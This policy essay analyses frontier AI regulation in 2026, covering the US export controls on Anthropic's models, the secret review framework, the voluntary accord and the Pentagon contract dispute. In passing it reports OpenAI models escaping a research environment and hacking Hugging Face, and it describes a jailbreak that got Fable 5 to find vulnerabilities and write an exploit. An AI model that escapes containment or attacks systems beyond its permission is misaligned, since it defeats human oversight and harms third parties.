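# Can Government Regulation of Frontier AI Avoid Political Favouritism and Overreach?

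## The case for regulating frontier AI and the fear of political misuse

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest capability of its time. That standard moves with the technology, so lawmakers who need a firmer one usually set a threshold for the computing power used in training. Very few companies reach it. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also develop frontier models in the United States, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

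A rule on frontier AI would apply to perhaps a dozen firms, and politicians know the people who run them. Six of their chief executives signed a voluntary accord on AI regulation with President Trump in September 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Food inspectors and car regulators rarely deal with so few companies, or with such prominent ones. This is largely why many people who want binding rules also worry about who would apply them.

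### Why governments consider rules, and which kinds

Hacking is the danger with the most evidence behind it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, took five months to design, build and secure a simulated company network called Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack on it in just over five hours with no human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The model ran without its usual safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, so the test does not show how an alert security team would fare. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had assisted a real attack that forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global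 action*.

The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review whose main points the law blog barnoldlaw (2026) reproduces, found that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* highlights the review's caveat that there is substantial uncertainty about how much the real danger has grown, since producing a weapon involves practical obstacles that advice does not remove.

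Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. This worry was mostly theoretical until July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a closed research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks. In a letter to Burnham that November, the AI Security Institute said it was highly uncertain but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them.

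Rules for frontier AI differ in how much they leave to officials' judgement. Disclosure rules leave the least. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety policies and risk analyses, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. Audit rules add an outside check on the developer's account. The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, would have government-licensed private evaluators audit the largest developers every year, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. Liability rules leave the judging to courts by letting injured people sue. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, another House draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

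Licensing and emergency orders give officials the most power. Under licensing, which Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would introduce, a developer may not release a model until the government approves it. Under an emergency order system, a developer may release a model freely until an official finds an imminent danger. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model on that ground, and it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in property damage. A politically motivated official could use licensing to hurt a company simply by not processing its application, whereas an emergency order requires the official to act and usually to give a reason.

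### Discretion, favouritism, overreach and capture

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among outcomes that the law leaves open. If a statute lets an agency block models that pose "unacceptable" risks, somebody at the agency decides which risks are acceptable. Every safety law needs some discretion, because legislators cannot foresee every model.

Political favouritism means treating a company better or worse because of its political ties, speech or donations. An agency could punish a developer by delaying its model because its chief executive criticised the president. Officials can also use the same power to reward companies or political groups. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gives two hypothetical examples. In one, an administration names the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to new models before an election and leaves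 out the Democratic committee. In the other, a president restricts one company's model but allows a model from a competitor, perhaps one in which his family has invested. Rewards are probably harder to police than punishments, because a blocked company knows it was blocked and can sue. A company that gets a quick approval has no reason to complain, and its rivals may never learn how the decision was made.

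Overreach is the use of a power beyond the purpose or limits the legislature set for it. An official with authority to check a model for hacking ability overreaches by asking why the model's answers contradict federal policy. This is still overreach if the agency even-handedly asks every developer the same question. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee, or one company in it. An agency would be captured if it copied its test requirements from the largest developer's existing practice and no newcomer could afford to meet them. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

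Outsiders often cannot tell an abuse of power from an honest decision. The Center for American Progress fiercely criticises the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic, but concedes that the June 2026 export order, which took two of the company's models off the market, may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It suspects abuse because of the administration's record and the secrecy around its policy for frontier models. Requiring officials to publish their reasons could at least give critics something to check.

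### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's framework

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addresses both the case for regulating frontier AI and the fear of political misuse. Amodei explains that Anthropic had until then asked only for disclosure laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, and a law written too early could have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. He draws on Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy to argue that, with a fixed list of requirements, those that turn out to matter very little can take 95% of the compliance effort. He changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

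Amodei now wants frontier models to be regulated somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power, and the government could block the release of a model with unacceptable risks. This power would cover only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Amodei adds that there "must be protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The essay does not specify these measures, but Amodei wants them because he doubts that either governments or companies can safely hold AI this powerful without checks on each.

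The specifics are in the *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) released with the essay. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test for the four risks, publish the results and engage an independent evaluator. Under one approach that Anthropic sketches for blocking unsafe models, a government agency could act on any of these violations:

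- the developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluation;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

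Anthropic also proposes what it calls safeguards against overreach. The agency would have to go to court for any remedy, though in an imminent catastrophe a provisional order could take effect at once and would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency could act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk, a limit that Anthropic calls "cabined discretion". It would have to hold models of equivalent capability to the same standards and could not favour or penalise a developer on grounds unrelated to the evaluation record or the four risks. A developer could challenge any remedy through a fast-track court review.

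These safeguards would help, but they leave gaps. Even with limited discretion, an official must decide whether an evaluator was qualified enough and had enough time, and a hostile official could use that judgment against a company whose model had passed. Court enforcement would reduce this risk, since the agency would first have to persuade a judge. But Anthropic presents its safeguards as options that legislators can combine as they choose, so a legislature could create the agency without requiring court enforcement. Anthropic also has a stake in the outcome, since it would be subject to these rules and had been in a legal fight since February 2026 with the Department of Defense, which wanted to designate it a supply chain risk.

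### The rival positions

Free-market critics think that no list of safeguards would prevent political misuse. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that if developers need government approval to sell a finished model, an administration can demand concessions in return. The early concessions may serve the public, such as proof that the model will not help build a cyberweapon, but a later administration can use the same power to demand something else. Loesel's example is China, where platforms had to register their algorithms from 2022 and generative AI services from 2023. Regulators then began to withhold approval until a model satisfied them on "core socialist values", which turned registration into licensing. China has no independent courts that could have stopped this, so the example shows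 how a registry can become a licensing system but is weaker evidence that this would happen under American judges. Loesel would rather keep voluntary testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body.

Sacks, who left the White House post in March 2026, calls the proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for licences. Sacks argues that developers would wait in line for approval while their Chinese rivals would not, and that the cost would shut out competitors. After Democrats won Congress in November, Sacks predicted that regulators would refuse to release a model until its developer had dealt with their concerns about "disinformation and misinformation", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Sacks acknowledges the risks, describing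 Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon" in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, but wants product liability to discipline developers instead of an approval body, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

Kahn replies to Sacks that heavily regulated trades still have plenty of competition. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, all of which must follow food safety rules. Amodei answers the capture charge by noting that the rules Anthropic supports often exempt smaller companies or less capable models. Both replies address cost and competition but do little to address favouritism, because a health inspector with thousands of restaurants to visit has little political interest in any one of them.

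Safety advocates fear that the government could identify a dangerous model but be unable to stop it in time. Many of them attacked a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn of 2026, which would let a court halt a model only if a catastrophe were imminent. Nathan Calvin, whose comments appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the draft would probably make such an order harder to get than it is under existing law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, argues that a judge can weigh harms against benefits for an ordinary workplace hazard, but a permanent loss of control cannot be undone, so the government should take the model down first and argue in court afterwards. He takes the potential for abuse seriously, especially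 abuse of threats, but still prefers giving the government a formal power that can be quickly challenged in court to the improvised one it has now.

The legal researcher Charlie Bullock, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, points out that Anthropic's draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly on rulemaking and emergency shutdown, the provisions that a president with a grudge against one company could most easily abuse. The provisions that best protect the public from a dangerous model are therefore also the easiest to use against an unpopular developer. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, accepts both points and wants safeguards against abuse that don't set the bar so high that the power is never used.

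The remaining camp bases its case on what officials already do. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration built a de facto licensing system from export controls and requests that companies dared not refuse. By July 2026 AI companies needed to "keep the government happy", according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some executives who had backed Trump's deregulation came to call the ad hoc crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. The Center proposes a statute that would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

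Much of the disagreement arises because the camps compare a regulator with different things. Loesel and Sacks compare it with a market in which nobody needs permission. In the United States that market no longer existed by the summer of 2026, and Sacks himself publicly defended the administration's June export order the day after it was issued. This weakens the free-market argument against a statute but doesn't defeat it, because a new law could add a power without removing the old ones. Cimino says that Anthropic's draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security authorities.

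Under any statute, particular people would also have to decide which developers it covers, who tests their models, what finding justifies blocking a model, and who runs the agency. How much of each decision can the law settle in advance, and how much will depend on whoever holds the office?

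## How the US government controlled model releases in 2026 without a dedicated law

In the summer of 2026 the United States had no federal statute on the release of frontier models, but officials still controlled releases. They relied on an executive order that invited developers to cooperate and an export law that, as the Commerce Department read it, let them restrict a model already on sale.

### The June executive order

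President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Most of the order, which the AI policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's own cyber defences. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to design a process for reviewing frontier models before release. The review covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

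The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark to measure how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director, but does not need their agreement. There is probably good reason to keep the tests secret, since developers could train their models to do well on published ones. But because of the secrecy, a developer cannot check whether the NSA held its competitors to the same threshold.

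A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". This period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order doesn't limit how long a model can stay at the partner stage.

The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access. This access is meant to promote secure innovation and help protect critical infrastructure, for instance by letting a bank find flaws in its software before criminals can use the same model to look for them. The order contains no criteria for deciding between two banks that both want access. Choosing partners is probably the easiest step to use as a reward, because the organisations left out have no published standard to cite.

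Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The disclaimer limits only what can be done under that section. A later clause preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws, and another denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court. An agency with a licensing power from another statute could therefore still use it on a frontier model, and the developer could not sue over the disclaimer. The Commerce Department used such a power ten days after the signing.

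### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two models share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

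Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration.

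At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes the letter. Anthropic immediately needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody that night.

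The administration did not comment on its reasons in the days that followed. The fullest account from its side came from David Sacks, who had already left the White House. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account. According to Sacks, a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. He said the result had the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that they used the export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Lutnick's letter suggests a further worry, because one of the rules it cites concerns the diversion of American technology to foreign military intelligence services. He did not explain what those services could do with the models.

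Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence and said the technique essentially amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. It later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find them. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit.

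If those results are right, the shutdown denied attackers very little that the Amazon technique would have given them. But the results come from the company with the most to gain from them, and they cover only that technique. After learning of one hole in the safeguards, a government might reasonably have wondered how many more there were. Anthropic concedes that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, and argues that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a frontier model.

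Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that Lutnick was satisfied with the safeguards. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not say what this involved. He reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed off the market for a few more days.

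The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, the case for switching off the whole model looks weaker.

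Lutnick described the fix more vaguely, writing on X that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). A classifier that blocks hacking requests would fit that description, but so would a change to what the model says about foreign policy. There is no evidence that anyone asked Anthropic for such a change, but a standard this loose would not stop a future official from asking for one.

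When the controls ended, Anthropic also committed to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. These commitments probably make the public safer, and Anthropic presents them as an extension of nearly two years of existing cooperation. But it negotiated them with a department that was keeping Anthropic's newest product off the market. The commitments fit Turner Loesel's prediction that the first concessions officials extract will be public-spirited.

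One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a shared standard for judging jailbreaks might have prevented it. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. Officials could apply the standard to every developer, which would make it harder to single one out. The drawback is that some of the largest developers are writing it.

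### Is access to a model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American controls on exports of "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods and technology with military uses. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations, rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS usually publishes its restrictions, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter to notify it that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, without public notice or comment.

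BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that they typically require licences for dealings with specific customers in China, and often come before a broader public rule. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was the same kind of tool, but it covered everyone in the world who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

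Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell an individual company that it needs a licence because of the risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. However, it finds no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

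The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, covers emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It helps the government in one respect, because it expressly lists informing a person that they need a licence as a type of interim control. But it applies to technology that the government has identified under an earlier subsection. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, a regular process involving the Defense, Energy and State departments identifies that technology, and the law also calls for a period of public comment.

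In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had gone through this process. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether officials had tested them against the same standard, and who would decide when Fable 5 could return. The answers would help show whether the order was neutral between companies.

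Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered some of them at a House hearing in July, which S&P Global (2026) covered. Kessler testified that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, because the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications and an "is informed" letter is a different procedure. That may well be right about licence applications, but it doesn't settle whether anyone had identified Anthropic's models as an emerging technology in the way section 4817 describes. Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, which is CAISI's function, and denied that it rested on a phone call from Jassy. Kessler neither confirmed nor denied that Jassy had raised concerns.

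The theory that using a model counts as exporting it was new as well. Export law was developed for things that move, such as machine parts or blueprints. Fable 5's weights, the numbers that make up the model, never left Anthropic's servers. Someone using the model in Paris sent a question to those servers and received an answer. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown notes that the whole industry relied on this advice. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access within export law, which would have had little point if BIS already had that power.

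The government could argue that access to a model is a way of acquiring the technology behind it. A foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own on the answers, which is called distillation, and Anthropic has often complained that Chinese companies do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak. Under the regulations, sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if there is a "release" of the technology, and BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access is not enough. The regulations don't treat giving a foreigner object code, the version of a program that computers run, as this kind of export, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The essay compares distillation to this kind of reverse engineering and concludes that it should not count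 either.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the government has a better argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. If a foreigner asks Fable 5 how to build a controlled hacking tool and gets a usable answer, that answer might itself be an export. This would justify controls on some of the model's answers. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter did not make this argument, since it named the models but no controlled item they might help someone build. Rozenshtein calls the legal basis plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it "novel and uncertain".

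A court could have chosen between them. On 23 June Legion, a company that makes software for litigators and employs Canadian developers, sued the government in Washington. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's claim in the filing that losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm. Legion also argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the statute. It dropped the case after the government withdrew the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

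So no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful, and the Commerce Department can rely on the same theory again. Suing may take months, while the department can end the restriction whenever it likes, so the quickest way back to the market for a company in Anthropic's position is to negotiate. Officials who use the power this way may therefore never have to defend it in court.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

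On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* calls the partners "government-approved", which implies more government control than OpenAI's statement does. OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

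OpenAI released the model widely about two weeks later. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios had reported on 8 July that the administration had given the release the "green light". The White House maintained that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. Altman later described the process as very productive. No law required OpenAI to wait, and no official publicly threatened the company.

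However, it had just seen the Commerce Department restrict Anthropic. When Representative Ami Bera later asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the path in the June order. This reply is the best evidence that the voluntary process was not entirely voluntary, because it comes from the official in charge of the compulsory one.

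The agencies met the order's 1 August deadline for finishing the framework. Two days later, the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by the advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent a letter asking for its publication. Gold (2026) first reported the letter in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

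The coalition's main complaint was about competition. According to *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026), the White House had previewed the framework for a selected group of technology companies and had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. A large developer that has read the rules can plan its next model and release schedule around them, while a newcomer about to cross the NSA's threshold has to guess what they are. This favours incumbents even if nobody intended it to.

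National security probably doesn't require this much secrecy. The June order made the benchmark classified but did not require the framework around it to be classified. The government could publish how long a review takes, who makes each decision, how it chooses trusted partners and how a developer can object, while keeping every test question secret.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported that the White House had not answered repeated requests for comment. The government appears not to have announced its release by early December. Reviews have gone ahead without it, and Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the result of a review, or even reveal that one took place, so outsiders cannot compare how long companies waited or what officials asked of each.

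### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Elon Musk signed for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, alongside Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the text at length. Each company is to have four layers of control:

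1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry;
2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator, which assesses the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. It also leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. The signatories accepted that turning the commitments into law over time may make sense. Officials met the companies on 3 December to agree on dates, which The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists. The companies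 are to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees will aim to have met by then to review compliance.

The accord resembles the voluntary pledges that President Biden obtained from many of the same companies in July 2023. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, doubts that such pledges are enough now, after a summer in which AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew they would not suffice and followed them with an executive order. Trump later revoked the order.

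The accord leaves officials little power to abuse for political favouritism, because developers choose their own auditors and no agency supervises them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes it for this reason. Cato's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* adds that the pledges could still have some force, because the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, may be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise.

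But the accord does not change the government's other powers. Cato asks whether a company that passes its audit could still face an export control like the one on Fable 5, and the text does not rule this out. The signatories accepted new duties and got no protection in return. Smaller developers had no say in commitments that courts might later treat as the standard for the whole industry.

### Legitimate response or de facto licensing

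The June order plausibly responded to a real danger. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The warning came from Amazon, which had money in Anthropic and little obvious reason to sabotage it. The government lifted its controls within 18 days, after a technical fix addressed the reported problem. It also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to delay a model, which it would have had no reason to do if it only wanted to hurt Anthropic. Congress had provided no dedicated power for a case like this, so an official who sincerely believed that Fable 5 was dangerous had to improvise. In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, writes that the order may reflect a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response to one.

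The charge that the order was disproportionate is easier to support. The free-market R Street Institute argues that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and the order raises the question of whether the government can now switch off an American model whenever someone reports one. Anthropic's tests suggest that other models could do what the Amazon report described, yet the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them in the same way.

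This difference in treatment and the February designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk are also the main evidence for a political motive. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export order, writing that each day proved the Pentagon had been right to have "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building". This shows that one cabinet member connected the two disputes, but it does not show that Lutnick, who signed the letter, did so. There is also an innocent explanation for the difference. Fable 5 was already on sale when the jailbreak came to light, whereas OpenAI could hold GPT-5.6 back. Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw the model would strengthen this explanation if true, but Anthropic's published account includes no such request.

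Some critics call the system de facto licensing, a charge that does not depend on the government's motive. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration now in effect decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets early access and when the public gets access, without a law authorising it to do so. The Cato Institute, which has very different politics, calls it "a licensing system in disguise". Cato also opposes formal licensing, but considers the informal kind worse in some ways. A licensing agency set up by Congress would have to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasoning and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic got its models back through private talks.

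The Fable 5 episode is poor evidence for Cato's inference that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, because Anthropic had not refused them. By its own account, Anthropic worked with the US government, the British AI Security Institute and private testers for thousands of hours before launch to find weaknesses in the model's safeguards. The episode instead suggests that a company can cooperate before launch and still lose its model three days later, which is arguably worse for developers.

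"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because Lutnick's letter imposed a licence requirement. The term fits GPT-5.6 less well, because OpenAI agreed to a request and there is no public record of what would have happened had it declined. Kessler's remark makes the threat fairly clear for later models, but the government has not yet carried it out against a developer that stayed outside the process.

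The worst abuses that critics describe remain hypothetical. The Center for American Progress finds it "easy to imagine" officials secretly demanding changes to a model's answers as a condition of its release, and it cites the administration's order against "woke AI" as a reason to worry, but it gives no example of this happening. There is also no documented case of officials picking a trusted partner for its politics, or holding back one developer's model to help a rival.

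That is weaker reassurance than it would be under an open system, because the people who would know about such a demand are the officials who made it and a company that needs their goodwill for its next release. Fable 5 became a public controversy because hundreds of millions of people had access to the model when it disappeared. If officials hold back a model that has never been on sale, its developer may well keep quiet, and nobody else will notice.

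## Government pressure on what AI companies and their models say

No court examined why the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, so its motives can only be inferred. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is much better documented. Officials announced their reasons on social media, the government had to file its internal documents, and two federal courts reviewed the case in 2026, reaching opposite results.

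### The contract dispute

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, used a version named Claude Gov. Its terms allowed some uses that Anthropic forbids ordinary customers, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person deciding that it should. These limits were contractual promises. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical way to enforce them.

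For a long time the department did not treat the limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

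The department held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the administration, argues that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is a reasonable position for a buyer, and Lin agreed that the department could choose whichever supplier it liked. In such disputes, the buyer usually goes to another supplier.

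On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instead gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The first would have meant treating Anthropic as a danger to national security, and the second as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

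The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then accused Anthropic on X of "a master class in arrogance" and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, his announcement would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll.

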